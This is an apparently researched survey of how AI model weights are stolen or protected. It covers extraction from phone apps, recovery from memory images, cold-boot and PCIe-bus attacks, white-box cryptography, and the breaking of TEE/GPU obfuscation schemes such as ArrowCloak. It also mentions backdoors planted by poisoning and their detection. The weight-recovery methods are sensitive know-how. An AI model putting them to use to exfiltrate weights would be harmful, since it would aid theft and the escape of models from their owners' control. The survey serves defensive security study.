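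The researchers managed to start the machine-learning feature in only 29 of the 82 apps they selected, partly because many of the Chinese ones were loan or banking apps that required a local phone number or bank account. They recovered models from 18 of the 29. The paper gives this share as 66%, but it is 62%, and the abstract could be read as applying the figure to all protected apps. The 18 apps are 22% of the 82 selected. The results provide little evidence about encryption in the other 53 apps, because the researchers never got as far as testing it.

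In the remaining 11 apps, the feature ran but the program failed to find the model. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the program's limits. They kept it simple to represent an attacker of moderate skill, so a more determined attacker would probably do better. But they prioritized apps whose models looked easy to extract and allowed two hours for each, so the 62% may be too high for protected apps in general.

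Most of the recovered models stayed decrypted in memory for some time. Of the 15 that the paper describes individually, 12 were still there when the app freed the memory, so an observer did not have to catch the moment of decryption.

Some developers had added further layers of protection. One loan app encrypted each model, then encrypted the archive that held them. Another app encrypted both its models and the code that ran them. A malware scanner left its model readable but encrypted the list of more than a thousand features that the model took as input. Sun and colleagues recovered the hidden material in all three cases, because each app had to decrypt it before running its model.

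Developers often buy models from specialist suppliers, so the same encrypted file appears in many apps. One model, which checks that a camera is pointed at a living person and not a photograph, appeared in 81 apps. Sun and colleagues estimate that 347 apps used the models they recovered, with the same protection. A thief can steal a shared model from whichever app containing it is easiest to attack.

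### Decryption in the vendors' toolkits

Developer documentation for toolkits that run models describes the same sequence of steps. According to the documentation for OpenVINO, Intel's toolkit, the runtime "requires model decryption before loading", and developers should decrypt the model into a temporary block of memory and load it from there. OpenVINO does not supply the encryption, and its documentation refers developers to outside tools such as OpenSSL. The documentation also suggests using Intel SGX, a type of trusted execution environment, to protect the decryption secrets, but the decrypted model still passes through the temporary block.

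The game engine Unity has functions for saving and loading encrypted models, and the loading function decrypts the model before the game runs it. Unity's *Encrypt a model* states that only a user with the right key will be able to read the weights "from disk". This accurately describes encryption at rest and makes no claim of protection in memory.

Some developers keep the model off the disk and download it each time the app needs it. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) points out that an attacker with privileged access to the phone can still capture the model as it enters the inference engine, the software that runs it. Most of these engines are open source, which makes the loading step easy to identify. The researchers did not need to capture the model this way for Google's SafetyCore, the study's main subject. They recovered it by examining files.

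### Using the model without breaking the encryption

An attacker who only wants to use a model can let the app decrypt it. Ren, Zuo and colleagues built a tool that automates this (*DeMistify*, 2024). They identified 2,207 apps with machine-learning features among 427,471 popular free apps on Google Play, removed those that crashed or had no recognisable service, and tested the remaining 1,511.

In an Android app, the model usually runs in a compiled library, which the rest of the app calls through a small set of functions. The tool traces these calls back to the highest-level functions that still belong to the machine-learning feature. It finds the order in which the app calls those functions and the settings the app passes to them, then generates a script that makes the same calls with the attacker's input.

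One finance app that Ren and colleagues examined lets customers log in by face recognition. At start-up it checks a licence file and loads the model, and later it passes the model a picture from the camera. If an attacker's script calls the start-up function, the licence check still succeeds because the genuine app is presenting its own licence. If the model is encrypted, the app decrypts it as usual, so the attacker doesn't need the key or any knowledge of the file format.

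The scripts produced the expected results in 1,250 of the 1,511 apps (82.73%). That rate covers apps of all kinds, few of which used encryption.

| How the app stored its models | Apps tested | Share in which the model ran |
|---|---|---|
| Readable by common tools | 401 | 68% |
| Custom format | 1,025 | 92% |
| Encrypted | 85 | 45% |
| All | 1,511 | 83% |

The result for encrypted models was 38 apps out of 85, a small enough sample that the true rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. It is also unclear how much of the difference is due to encryption, since the scripts did worse on readable models than on those in custom formats. When Ren and colleagues examined failures by hand, they found incomplete program analysis, models missing from the phone and inputs they could not supply, such as electrocardiograms. They did not list encryption as a cause. They also left out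 apps with heavy protection against reverse engineering, whose developers may have cared most about theft.

An attacker who has the app and a script on their own phone effectively has a working copy of the model, provided the app does not need the developer's server. Ren and colleagues suggest that an attacker could put the app and script in the cloud and offer the model as a free service. The attacker can also query the model without limit. In one test, Ren and colleagues trained an imitation of a smile detector on up to 24,000 face images, then altered images to fool the imitation. The share of altered images that also fooled the original rose from 11% with the smallest training set to 42% with the largest.

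### Apple's Core ML

Apple has an advantage over most app developers because it controls the phone's operating system as well as the encryption. *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc* (Pastuszak, 2026) examines Core ML, Apple's system for running models in apps, and finds that a developer who selects encryption gets a model file encrypted with AES-128. Apple's server holds the key, and the phone downloads it when the app first starts. Apple's copy-protection system, FairPlay, handles the key and the decryption, and Apple has heavily obfuscated FairPlay's code.

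Pastuszak, a security consultant, was able to use the model without obtaining the key or a decrypted file. He attached a debugger to the running app, found the functions that make predictions and called them with his own inputs. The app returned the model's answers, as the Android apps had done for Ren and colleagues.

Pastuszak's analysis suggests that Core ML protects the exact weights better than the schemes Sun and colleagues defeated. It is weaker evidence about what an observer of memory could find, because he does not report searching memory for the decrypted weights. He also demonstrated his method but did not survey apps, so there is no success rate to compare with the Android studies.

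### Language models on phones

*FlexServe* (2026), which describes a system for running language models securely, reports that developers are increasingly adding these models to their apps. It warns that an attacker who takes over the kernel, the core of the operating system, can steal the weights while the model runs. *TZ-LLM* (2025) notes that some apps encrypt only the model file and leave the parameters readable in memory. That statement comes from an earlier study of apps, so it is not new evidence about language models.

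TZ-LLM proposes running the model inside TrustZone, the trusted execution environment in many phone processors. This is difficult because such environments have limited memory and computing power. Several designs therefore run only the light operations inside and send the large matrix multiplications, with disguised weights, to the phone's ordinary graphics processor.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, tested how well the disguises work. In a simple version, the protected environment shuffles the columns of the weight matrix $W$ with a permutation $P$ and multiplies each column by a secret number, using a diagonal matrix $D$. The graphics processor receives $WPD$ and multiplies the inputs $X$ by it. The protected environment then removes the disguise from the result:

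$$(XWPD)\,D^{-1}P^{T}=XW.$$

Shuffling the columns of a weight matrix and multiplying each by a number takes little compute, but it hides too little. Multiplying a column by a number changes its length and may reverse it, but leaves it on the same line, and shuffling only changes its position in the matrix. These models are fine-tuned versions of public ones, so their columns still point in nearly the same directions as the public columns, and an attacker can match them up. Zhou and colleagues found that two other common disguises, which add a simple secret matrix to the weights, also leave much of this information exposed.

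Zhou and colleagues' attack produced close imitations of models protected by combinations of these methods. It used the public model, several differently disguised copies of the same weights and a small set of labelled examples, typically less than 1% of the original training data. They tested it in the laboratory on four models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. They also propose stronger disguises, which on average left the attack only as accurate as one without access to the weights. They did not test the new disguises against an attack designed to defeat them, and they do not claim that the disguises are secure in general.

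Apple's own language model may be better protected than the models in ordinary apps. As far as researchers at RSAC, a cybersecurity organisation, could determine, users and apps cannot read its plaintext weights directly and must go through Apple's programming interface. This finding covers only access under the operating system's rules, so it does not establish what someone who got beneath the operating system could read.

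### Raising the cost of copying

Sun and colleagues contacted 12 major vendors whose models they had obtained, and five replied. One that shipped unencrypted models was waiting for hardware that could protect them. Another assumed that malicious users might eventually get some model data, but not in a practically useful form. Imperfect protection is usually defended this way, on the grounds that it only has to make copying more trouble than it is worth.

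Huang, Zheng and colleagues conclude that stealing phone models remains "far from trivial", because custom encryption and unusual frameworks make it harder to find a model, decrypt it and get it working elsewhere. In tests by Sun and colleagues, however, having to register or open a bank account stopped the researchers more often than encryption did.

The extra effort of extracting an encrypted model seems small compared with the model's value. Sun and colleagues cite licence fees of $50,000 to $200,000 a year for unlimited offline use of one supplier's software, and estimate that developing a model might cost about $770,000. At the $145,000 salary they assume for an engineer, the two hours they allowed per app would cost about $150, though building the tools takes longer. Thieves may also be able to copy a licence file, which requires no decryption. The study found 60 cases in which different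 companies' apps used the same model licence, including one licence shared by 12 companies, and Sun and colleagues suspect that many of these uses were illegal.

Developers can also try to make stolen copies traceable. *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that adds a hidden ownership mark, or watermark, to a model already inside an app. The tool had an 81.14% success rate at adding the mark when tested on 403 Google Play apps. A watermark may help an owner prove theft, but it does not stop anyone from running the stolen copy.

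The argument that encryption protects weights by making them expensive to extract is weakest against an intelligence agency. A few hours or even months of expert work are a minor expense for an organisation with a budget of millions. The thief also pays for the extraction only once and can then copy the weights for almost nothing.

### From phones to data centres

The largest recovered model that Sun and colleagues list was 20 MB. Apple (2025) describes an on-device language model with about 3 billion parameters, trained to be stored at two bits each, or roughly 750 MB in total. A 140 GB model with 70 billion parameters is 7,000 times the size of the 20 MB model, so copying it is slower and more conspicuous. A large model may also be split across several accelerators, so that no single accelerator's memory holds all of it. The app studies did not have to deal with this, and they did not test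 recovery from complete memory images, which is a matter for laboratory work.

Phone owners also work under unusually good conditions, because they can restart an app as often as they like, fail repeatedly and take months without anyone noticing. A hostile cloud operator has similar freedom on its own machines, so the phone results apply best to that case. An intruder in someone else's data centre has to avoid detection and may lose access before finding the model. A company that deploys a model on servers can also protect it by choosing hardware with a trusted execution environment large enough to hold it, whereas an app developer has to support whatever phones its customers own.

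## Laboratory recovery of models from memory

Thistle, a vendor of device-security software, warns customers in its documentation that software with enough privilege can copy plaintext weights out of a running program's memory. Rebuilding the model from that copy is a separate step. The phone researchers could search an app's memory for something that still looked like a model file. On a server, the loader has usually taken the file apart by the time the model is running, leaving billions of unlabelled numbers in the accelerator's memory. An observer has to work out which numbers belong to the model, where each matrix begins and which layer uses it.

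The first layer of MobileNetV1, a small image classifier, has 864 weights in a 3×3×3×32 block. Memory holds them as a single row, with other data directly before and after. The same row would also fill a 27×32 or a 24×36 matrix, and an observer can't tell from the numbers where the row ends. An observer who starts reading one position too late puts every weight in the wrong place.

### Reading keys after power-off

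Encryption keys are much easier to find in memory than weights. In *Lest We Remember* (2008), Halderman, Schoen and colleagues showed that ordinary memory chips keep their contents briefly after the power goes off. At normal temperatures, the chips in six computers made between 1999 and 2007 took about 2.5 to 35 seconds to lose all their data. When the researchers cooled the chips to −50 °C, 99.9% of the bits survived a minute without power. This gave them time to restart the machine with a small program that copied its memory, or to move the chips to another computer.

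Halderman and colleagues used "cold-boot" attacks to defeat the disk-encryption products BitLocker, TrueCrypt and FileVault. AES software derives working values from its key by a fixed rule, so a search program can look for stretches of memory that obey the rule and use it to correct errors. Even with 10% of the bits decayed, Halderman's team could reconstruct nearly any 128-bit AES key within seconds.

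If 0.1% of the bits in a memory image were wrong, about 1.6% of the 16-bit weights would contain an error, and an attacker could not identify them from the neighbouring weights. An attacker with the encryption key can instead decrypt the stored file and get every weight exactly, along with the tensor names and shapes. Rebuilding a model from raw memory therefore matters mainly when the attacker can't get the key, perhaps because the program erased it after loading or a hardware security module never released it.

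### Traffic between host and GPU, and leftover data

Another early experiment recovered models from the PCIe link between the host and the GPU. In *Hermes Attack*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) considered a company that sells its model inside a machine, such as a surveillance device, and a customer who wants to avoid the annual licence fee. They assumed that the customer could not break into the host or the GPU, and that the host might have full disk encryption and a trusted execution environment. But the customer owned the machine and could attach a device to record the unencrypted data crossing the link.

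A single run produced millions of packets, often out of order, and only 1% to 2% of them were useful. The traffic also had no labels for layer types. The researchers therefore ran models they already knew and recorded which GPU program each type of layer used, then used those records to identify the layers of an unfamiliar model. They rebuilt three image classifiers on each of three consumer GPUs, taking 5 to 17 minutes per model. The copies had the same accuracy as the originals on 10,000 test images.

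Recording the link would be harder to time on a language-model server, because the weights cross it only at start-up and someone who attaches a recorder later has to wait for a restart. Someone observing the accelerator's memory can start at any time.

Memory may also contain data from a model that has stopped running, because software often frees memory without erasing it. If the system doesn't clear the leftover data before reassigning the memory, the data could be valuable to the next customer on a shared GPU. It adds little for the privileged adversary, who can read the live model. For anyone analysing a memory image, it is mostly a nuisance, because an abandoned tensor can look very much like one still in use.

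### Rebuilding a model from a memory image

The most direct evidence comes from forensic science. Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues (2024) wrote *AI Psychiatry* to help investigators examine models that had failed or been attacked. Their example is a self-driving car that continues to train its model on the road, misreads a traffic sign and crashes. Investigators need the model that was running at the time. The manufacturer's copy no longer matches it, and encryption may make any copy on the car's disk unreadable, so they have to recover it from memory.

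The researchers' tool, AiP, works from images of the computer's main memory and the GPU's memory. Much of the difficulty comes from frameworks, the software libraries used to build and run neural networks. TensorFlow and PyTorch both represent each layer as a chain of objects. A Python object holds the layer's name and settings, and lower-level objects hold its shape and the address of its weights. The details differ between the frameworks and change from version to version. In TensorFlow, some links are missing, so AiP cannot always get from a layer to its weights by following addresses. The GPU also has a separate address space and holds only the numbers, while all the information about what they mean is in main memory.

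AiP starts from Python's record of a program's objects, which the garbage collector uses to free the ones no longer in use. It goes through these objects until it finds one with the structure of a neural network, then uses it to list the names, shapes and sizes of the tensors the model should contain. It searches memory for tensors that match the list, rejecting those that contain invalid addresses or have a reference count of zero, which means that no other object is using them. If a tensor's address falls within the GPU's memory, AiP reads the weights from the GPU image.

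For the first layer of MobileNetV1, this search found three candidates. Two of them did not lead to valid GPU memory and had reference counts of zero, so AiP kept the third.

The recovered objects contain many memory addresses that were valid only on the original machine. AiP therefore creates an empty model with the same structure on the investigator's computer and copies the recovered weights into it.

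Oygenblik and colleagues tested AiP on five architectures, four that classify images and one that judges whether film reviews are positive. They ran each architecture in three versions of each of the two frameworks, making 30 models. AiP recovered every layer and weight of all 30.

| Framework | Weights per model | Invalid tensors rejected per model | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4 | 2.8 to 94.6 million | 8 to 849 | 17 minutes to 5.9 hours |
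| PyTorch 1.6, 1.10 and 1.11 | 0.9 to 60.3 million | 0 | 1 to 11 minutes |

Recovery time depended more on the framework than on the size of the model. In TensorFlow 2.3, recovering a model with 2.8 million weights took slightly longer than recovering one with 94.6 million. This suggests that larger models may also be practical to recover, although a model with 70 billion weights is about 740 times the size of the largest one tested.

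### Is the copy the same model?

To check the copies, the researchers ran each model on test data before and after recovery. The accuracy was the same to a tenth of a percentage point in all 30 cases. ResNet152 in TensorFlow, for example, scored 97.3% both times. Accuracy was also identical across the three versions of each framework, so the 30 models may be ten trained networks, each run in three versions of its framework.

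Two models can make different mistakes and still get the same score, so equal accuracy does not prove that they are the same. A further experiment by Oygenblik and colleagues makes such a difference unlikely. They continued to train two models while taking ten memory images of each, five minutes apart. Partway through, they added poisoned training data that planted a backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes the model misclassify any image carrying a particular mark. At every point, the recovered copy matched the running model both in accuracy and in how often the mark caused a misclassification. A faulty copy would be unlikely to reproduce the backdoor so exactly. Copying a model during training is also harder than copying an ordinary served model, whose weights don't change while it runs.

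Researchers could examine the recovered copies in ways that queries did not allow. In a test with several kinds of backdoor, a detection method that needed access to the weights found every backdoor in the recovered models, while one that used only inputs and outputs found none. The weight-based method also ran roughly 25 to 40 times faster.

The perfect success rate applies to software the researchers built the tool to handle. Supporting each further framework version required three to five new data structure definitions, and an unfamiliar framework would take more work. AiP also needs complete memory images, which a trusted execution environment is meant to stop anyone from taking.

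Renaming the layers would not stop AiP, because the framework must still give the GPU's software the correct shapes and addresses. Oygenblik and colleagues accept that a developer could defeat their tool by redesigning the framework, the GPU driver and the interface between them, which would be a very large undertaking. Some models run as compiled programs, without a framework. In *NeuroScope*, Wu, Zou and colleagues reverse-engineered one such program by observing it as it ran, even though its compiler was proprietary.

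### Recovering the code and larger language models

A model with custom layer types may need more than its weights and layer shapes to run. In *Achieving Zen*, Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models that other developers had adapted from open ones. For 13 of them, the weights and structure alone did not produce a working model in ONNX, a standard exchange format, because the code for the custom parts was missing.

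The researchers' tool, Zen, also recovers the model's code from memory. Python compiles source code into a simpler form called bytecode, which stays in memory while the program runs. Zen finds the bytecode for the model's layers and compares it with a library of known open models. It then modifies the closest match's code to include whatever the recovered model does differently. Once recovered, all 14 adapted models ran, as did the seven open models they came from. The researchers point out that encrypting the program's files would not have prevented this.

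The 21 models include Llama 2, with 6.7 billion weights, and Llama 3, with 8 billion. These are the largest models in this line of work, but the evidence that they were recovered correctly is weaker than for the image models. The researchers gave each recovered Llama model 100 text samples and read the output to see whether it was reasonable and took account of context. A model with some damaged weights might pass that test, so comparing the recovered weights with the published files would have been stricter.

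The paper also does not make clear whether the Llama weights came from main memory or the GPU's memory. The machine had 64 GB of main memory and one GPU with its own memory, and the paper describes imaging only main memory. An 8-billion-weight model takes up 16 GB at two bytes per weight, so main memory could have held a complete copy. The experiment therefore does not clearly show recovery of a large language model from a GPU.

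To recreate the code, Zen relies on finding a similar open model. This worked well in the test, for which the researchers had chosen models because they were adapted from open ones. A leading AI company's own architecture might not closely resemble any public model.

### Models split across accelerators

None of these experiments recovered a model divided among several accelerators, let alone one spread over many machines. Some research on weight theft assumes that the attacker has already solved this problem. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026), for example, assumes an attacker who has broken into the server and obtained the unencrypted weights, and examines how the attacker could get them out of the data centre. That assumption is reasonable for studying data transfer, but it is not evidence that anyone can rebuild the model.

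Whether someone could do this has to be inferred from how such models run. In one common arrangement, each accelerator holds a slice of every large matrix. Take again the two layers that compute $W_2\,\sigma(W_1x)$, with $\sigma$ acting on each entry separately. Cut $W_1$ into horizontal slices $A_1,\dots,A_k$ and $W_2$ into matching vertical slices $B_1,\dots,B_k$, and give accelerator $i$ the pair $A_i$ and $B_i$. Then

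$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1x)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}B_i\,\sigma(A_ix).$$

Each accelerator computes one term, and the system adds the results. The terms can be added in any order, so an adversary who found all the pairs could make a working copy of these layers without knowing the order of the accelerators. Order matters when different machines hold successive layers of the model.

Splitting the model in this way means more copying, but the slices are still intelligible. With eight accelerators, a 140 GB model needs 17.5 GB on each one. The adversary has to copy memory from all eight, but not at the same moment, because the weights stay fixed while the service runs. An update during the copying could leave the adversary with a mixture of two versions. This is a particular risk in some training systems, where the serving machines regularly fetch new weights from the trainer.

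Jain and colleagues explain that frameworks usually place the weights within each accelerator in large continuous regions, in the order the program loads them. This regularity would help an observer. But serving software may merge several matrices into one or store them at lower precision with separate scaling factors. An observer would then have to reverse these changes or reproduce the software that uses the altered format.

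Therefore, a capable attacker with complete memory images could probably rebuild a frontier model, but the experiments do not show how long this would take, how often it would fail, or whether an intruder could copy that much memory unnoticed.

### What the operator knows

A cloud operator would start with much more information than a forensic analyst. The analyst may have a single memory image from an unfamiliar system, and much of AiP's process is working out which tensors to look for. The operator can read the program and its configuration files, which specify the framework, the layers and how the service divides them.

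The encrypted weight file may itself contain details that AiP has to reconstruct from Python objects. The readable header of a CryptoTensors file, for instance, contains most of them, so an adversary who has the header only needs to find the weight values in memory.

Serving software that splits tensors across accelerators needs a precise rule for getting from the whole tensor to each slice. *TensorCast* (2026), for example, describes a system that stores a model's tensors and delivers to each accelerator only the slice it needs. An operator who has the code can read the rule and apply it in reverse, but an outside analyst would have to infer it from the memory images.

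The operator also has time and repeated access, so it can take another memory image if the first is incomplete, or restart the service and watch the loader place each tensor in memory. It can then test the rebuilt copy by sending the same prompts to it and to the running service and comparing the answers. An analyst with one memory image from a wrecked car cannot make that comparison.

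## Experiments that run the program on chosen inputs

The experiments on memory images worked because the weights were in memory in plain form. A designer can instead have the program compute with disguised weights and correct the result afterwards, so that the original weights never appear in memory. A single memory image then contains only the disguised weights. An adversary who can also run the program learns more, because they can change one input while holding everything else fixed and see which values in memory change and by how much.

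### A masked layer

Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs and the weight matrix

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\2&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The input (1, 0) gives the output (3, 2), which is the first column of $W$. The input (0, 1) gives (1, 5), which is the second column, so two runs reveal the whole layer.

Now suppose the developer multiplies the first column by 2 and the second by 10, and stores only the result:

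$$W'=\begin{pmatrix}6&10\\4&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

The program never holds the original weights in memory. To get correct answers, it divides the first input by 2 and the second by 10 before it multiplies. For the input (1, 1), it computes $6\times0.5+10\times0.1=4$ and $4\times0.5+50\times0.1=7$, the same as the original layer.

An adversary who sees both steps already has a working copy, because they can save $W'$ and the two divisors and repeat the steps in the same order. To recover the exact weights, they can divide the columns of $W'$ by 2 and 10.

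Suppose the division happens inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), and the adversary can see only the result. If the adversary feeds in (1, 0) and sees (0.5, 0) arrive at the multiplication, they know that the first divisor is 2. To prevent this, the TEE would also have to disguise the values it passes to the multiplication.

In a real model the adversary chooses the prompt, which gives it only indirect control over the values that enter the fortieth layer. But it doesn't need inputs as tidy as (1, 0). If it can observe a layer's true inputs and outputs, it can put $n$ inputs side by side as the columns of a matrix $X$ and the matching outputs in a matrix $Y$. Then $Y=WX$, and if no input is a combination of the others,

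$$W=YX^{-1}.$$

A language model sends one list of values through each layer for every token, so recovering the weights of a layer with 4,096 inputs requires at least 4,096 tokens of text. Because rounding adds small errors, an adversary would in practice record more text and calculate the weights that fit best.

### White-box cryptography

For more than twenty years, cryptographers working on white-box cryptography have tried to hide a cipher's key inside a program that the attacker can read and run. This is a much smaller task than hiding a model, because the key in the most common version of AES is only 16 bytes long.

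The field began with designs that Chow and others published in 2002. AES first combines each byte $x$ of the message with a byte $k$ of the key by exclusive-or ($\oplus$), then looks up the result in a fixed public table $S$. The designs merge these two operations into one table, $T(x)=S(x\oplus k)$, so that the program never handles $k$ separately. But $S$ is public, so anyone can work out $k$ from $T$. To prevent this, the designs scramble the output of each table with a secret random function and build the inverse of that function into the next table. The scrambling and unscrambling cancel, like the factors of 2 and 10 in the masked layer, and only scrambled values appear in memory.

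Billet, Gilbert and Ech-Chatbi broke the AES design in 2004 by running parts of it on inputs of their choice. They took the tables for one round of AES, held all but one of the relevant input bytes at fixed values $c$, and varied the remaining byte $x$. An output byte then has the form

$$y_c(x)=Q\big(A(x)\oplus\beta_c\big),$$

where $Q$ is the secret scrambling, $A(x)$ covers everything that depends on $x$, and $\beta_c$ depends only on the fixed bytes. If the attacker repeats this with different fixed bytes $c'$ and combines the two results, $A$ drops out:

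$$y_c\big(y_{c'}^{-1}(t)\big)=Q\big(Q^{-1}(t)\oplus\beta_c\oplus\beta_{c'}\big).$$

The remainder depends only on the scrambling, which the attacker can analyse separately and then remove to reach the key. The whole attack takes about a billion steps, which an ordinary computer can do easily.

### Differential computation analysis

The 2004 attack required a detailed understanding of the design. In 2016, Bos and others introduced differential computation analysis, which needs almost none. It adapts a method that engineers already used to extract keys from smart cards by measuring their power consumption. A memory trace is a much cleaner signal than a power measurement because it contains exact values.

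The attacker runs the program on many different messages and records a trace of each run. It then guesses one byte of the key. For each message $x$, the guess $k$ predicts a particular bit of $S(x\oplus k)$, a value that ordinary AES would compute. The attacker sorts the traces into those where the predicted bit is 1 and those where it is 0, and compares the averages of the two groups at every point $t$ in the trace:

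$$\Delta_t(k)=\overline{m_t}\,\big|_{\text{bit}=1}-\overline{m_t}\,\big|_{\text{bit}=0},$$

where $m_t$ is the value recorded at point $t$. With a wrong guess, the sorting is close to random and the averages are nearly equal throughout. With the right guess, they usually differ clearly wherever the program handles a value related to the predicted bit.

The scrambling doesn't prevent this, because with a randomly chosen scrambling function, some output bit usually matches the predicted bit either more often or less often than half the time. Averaging over enough runs reveals this bias. The attacker tests 256 guesses for each of the 16 key bytes, or 4,096 in total, instead of up to $2^{128}$ guesses at the whole key.

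Smart cards resist the same method by splitting each sensitive value into random pieces that change with every run. A program that the adversary controls has no trustworthy source of randomness, because the adversary can replace the machine's random numbers with zeros or repeat a run with the same ones. The designer therefore has to derive the randomness from the input message, and the adversary can study how the program does this.

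### The WhibOx contests

The WhibOx public contests tested whether keeping a program's design secret would help protect the key hidden inside it. Designers submitted programs without having to explain how they worked, and anyone could try to extract the keys.

The 2017 contest received 94 AES programs, and attackers broke all of them. Only 13 lasted more than a day, and the strongest lasted 28 days. In 2019, three of the 27 entries were still unbroken when the contest closed, but Goubin, Rivain and Wang broke them the following year. The 2021 contest switched from AES to digital signatures, and attackers broke all 97 entries. The best designs delayed attackers by weeks or months. That may be useful for a payment app that replaces its keys often, but a developer can't make a model's old weights worthless by releasing new ones every month.

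In *OBSCURE*, Mercadier, Nguyen and colleagues judge that practical attacks, many fully automated, have broken every white-box design from academic research. They propose giving the program a small, tamper-proof chip. The program keeps its intermediate values encrypted and sends a few at a time to the chip, which decrypts them, carries out a few instructions and returns the results encrypted. Each value has a tag tied to the program's input, so an adversary can't mix values from different runs.

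If nobody can open the chip, the scheme satisfies the virtual black-box definition for the programs it supports. This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, which concerns software that the attacker can run without such a chip. An adversary who copies the obfuscated program still needs a chip with the right key to run it.

Mercadier and colleagues tried the method on a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. The chip can be very simple. Its largest version needs less than 1.3 KB of working memory, not counting encryption and decryption. But every calculation on secret values has to pass through the chip, and a large model needs billions of such calculations for each token.

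### Disguised models for phones

Some developers disguise the model itself. *ModelObfuscator*, by Zhou, Gao and colleagues, describes a tool for models in TensorFlow Lite, a format common in phone apps. The tool renames layers, so a convolution layer might become "Tozwyu". It also hides the parameters and structure, and inserts extra layers and connections. To keep the model's answers correct, it builds a matching version of the software library that runs the model. In tests on ten models, the disguised versions needed about 20% more storage and took almost no extra time to run.

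The tool is meant to defeat programs that read or convert model files, and it was tested only against those. It offers less protection against an adversary who can watch memory, because the modified library still has to carry out the original model's arithmetic. The adversary can follow a chosen input through the library and fit each layer from its inputs and outputs. The app can also still run the disguised model, which was all that Ren and colleagues' scripts needed.

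### Splitting the work between a TEE and a GPU

A disguise is harder to undo if part of the computation is hidden from the adversary, as in the phone designs that send disguised weights to an ordinary GPU and correct its results inside a TEE. Many designs also mask the inputs and outputs with random noise, so the adversary can't simply compute $YX^{-1}$.

These designs must strictly limit the TEE's computation. Suppose a layer has an $n\times n$ weight matrix $W$ and the inputs for $l$ tokens form the rows of a matrix $X$. The GPU takes about $n^2l$ steps to compute $XW$. If the TEE's corrections took nearly as many, the TEE could do the multiplication itself and would not need the GPU. Most designers therefore allow the TEE only about $nl$ steps, which is 768 times fewer for a small language model with $n=768$.

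The limit rules out the obvious solution of adding a matrix $R$ of independent random numbers to $W$. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou and colleagues point out that this would hide the weights well. But the TEE would then have to subtract $XR$ from the result, and computing $XR$ takes as long as computing $XW$. Designers instead use masks with a simple structure, which take less computation to remove, but attackers have repeatedly found ways to exploit that structure.

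### Matching columns to a public model

*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared eight earlier schemes. Seven had low enough overhead to meet the limit. They mainly shuffled or scaled the columns of the weight matrix, which leaves the columns' directions exposed, as in the phone schemes. The eighth mixed columns together, which hides their directions but requires much more work from the TEE.

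Wang and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning a public model changes the direction of its columns. They used cosine distance, which is 0 for two columns that point the same way and 1 for two at right angles. The average distance between a private column and its public original was 0.0006. The next-closest public column was at 0.80, and a random one was at 0.995. An attacker can therefore match each disguised column to the nearest public one with little risk of a mistake. Comparing the lengths of the matched columns gives a first estimate of the secret multipliers, and a short round of training corrects it.

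They tested this attack, ArrowMatch, against five of the schemes on versions of BERT, GPT-2 and ViT, an image model, with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The attacker also had labelled examples amounting to less than 1% of the training data. The stolen models were on average 1.67 times as accurate as models that an attacker could train without seeing the weights. With no protection, the figure was 1.70, so the five disguises removed almost none of the advantage of having the weights.

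### ArrowCloak and its failure

Wang and colleagues also proposed a repair, ArrowCloak, which turns each column away from its original direction. It replaces column $w_i$ with

$$\bar w_i=p_iw_i+q_iv,$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are secret numbers that differ from column to column and $v$ is a secret column that all of them share. It then shuffles the columns. The TEE has to multiply the inputs by only one extra column, $v$, to be able to remove the mask, so the correction stays cheap. Against ArrowCloak, the ArrowMatch attack did only slightly better than an attacker without the weights.

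In August 2026, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues broke this masking scheme in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*. The mask on each column is its own multiple of the same vector $v$. Because $v$ is a sum of many weight columns, it has a large norm and dominates the disguised matrix. The attack has four steps.

1. Find the line along which the disguised columns vary most, using a standard technique, singular value decomposition. In the layers tested, this was within 0.032 degrees of the true direction of $v$.
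2. Remove the part of every column that lies along that line, from the disguised and the public matrices alike.
3. Match the remaining parts by direction, so that each disguised column gets exactly one public partner.
4. For each pair, estimate $p_i$ and the amount of mask, then subtract the mask from the disguised column and divide by $p_i$.

The last step starts from the disguised column, so the result keeps what the private model learned in fine-tuning. The attack needs no model queries or labelled data, and it took about 12 seconds on BERT.

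Liu and colleagues tested the attack on six combinations of model and task, and it returned 99.92% to 100% of the columns to their correct positions. The three recovered text and image classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs, and their accuracy was within 1.6 percentage points of the originals'. Recovery was less exact for two image generators. Their pictures kept the main subject but differed in details.

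ArrowCloak came with an argument that undoing it would be as hard as learning with errors (LWE), a problem that modern obfuscation also relies on. Liu and colleagues found that the argument runs in the wrong direction. A valid proof would show that anyone who could undo ArrowCloak could also solve LWE. The designers had instead rewritten ArrowCloak to resemble an LWE problem, but it could still be much easier to solve. The standard LWE assumption also requires a random matrix and independent errors, whereas in ArrowCloak both come from the model's weights. Chiang and others had published a criticism of the LWE argument a few weeks earlier, but it did not include an attack.

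The natural fix is to use more shared columns, so that the masks no longer all lie on one line. Liu and colleagues tested this on a BERT model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative and calculated how much arithmetic the TEE would need.

| Shared mask columns | Recovered model agrees with the original | TEE's correction work, compared with doing all the multiplications itself |
|---|---|---|
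| 1 | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 95.5% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 90.0% | 25% |
| 256 | 74.4% | 50% |
| 512 | 48.1% | 100% |

With two possible answers, 48% agreement is no better than guessing, so 512 columns stopped this attack. But at that point the TEE does as much arithmetic as it would without the GPU. The attack still matched 99.98% of the columns correctly, but it failed because the masks covered too much of each column for it to separate the mask from the weights.

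### Changing the masks

Xiong et al. (2025) proposed another repair in *LoRO*, which adds a low-rank mask, built from a small number of secret columns. In their tests, an attacker who used the disguised weights reached 0.94 times the baseline accuracy, compared with at least 3.37 times under earlier schemes. Inference took 1.49 times as long as normal, compared with 112 times for running the whole model inside the TEE.

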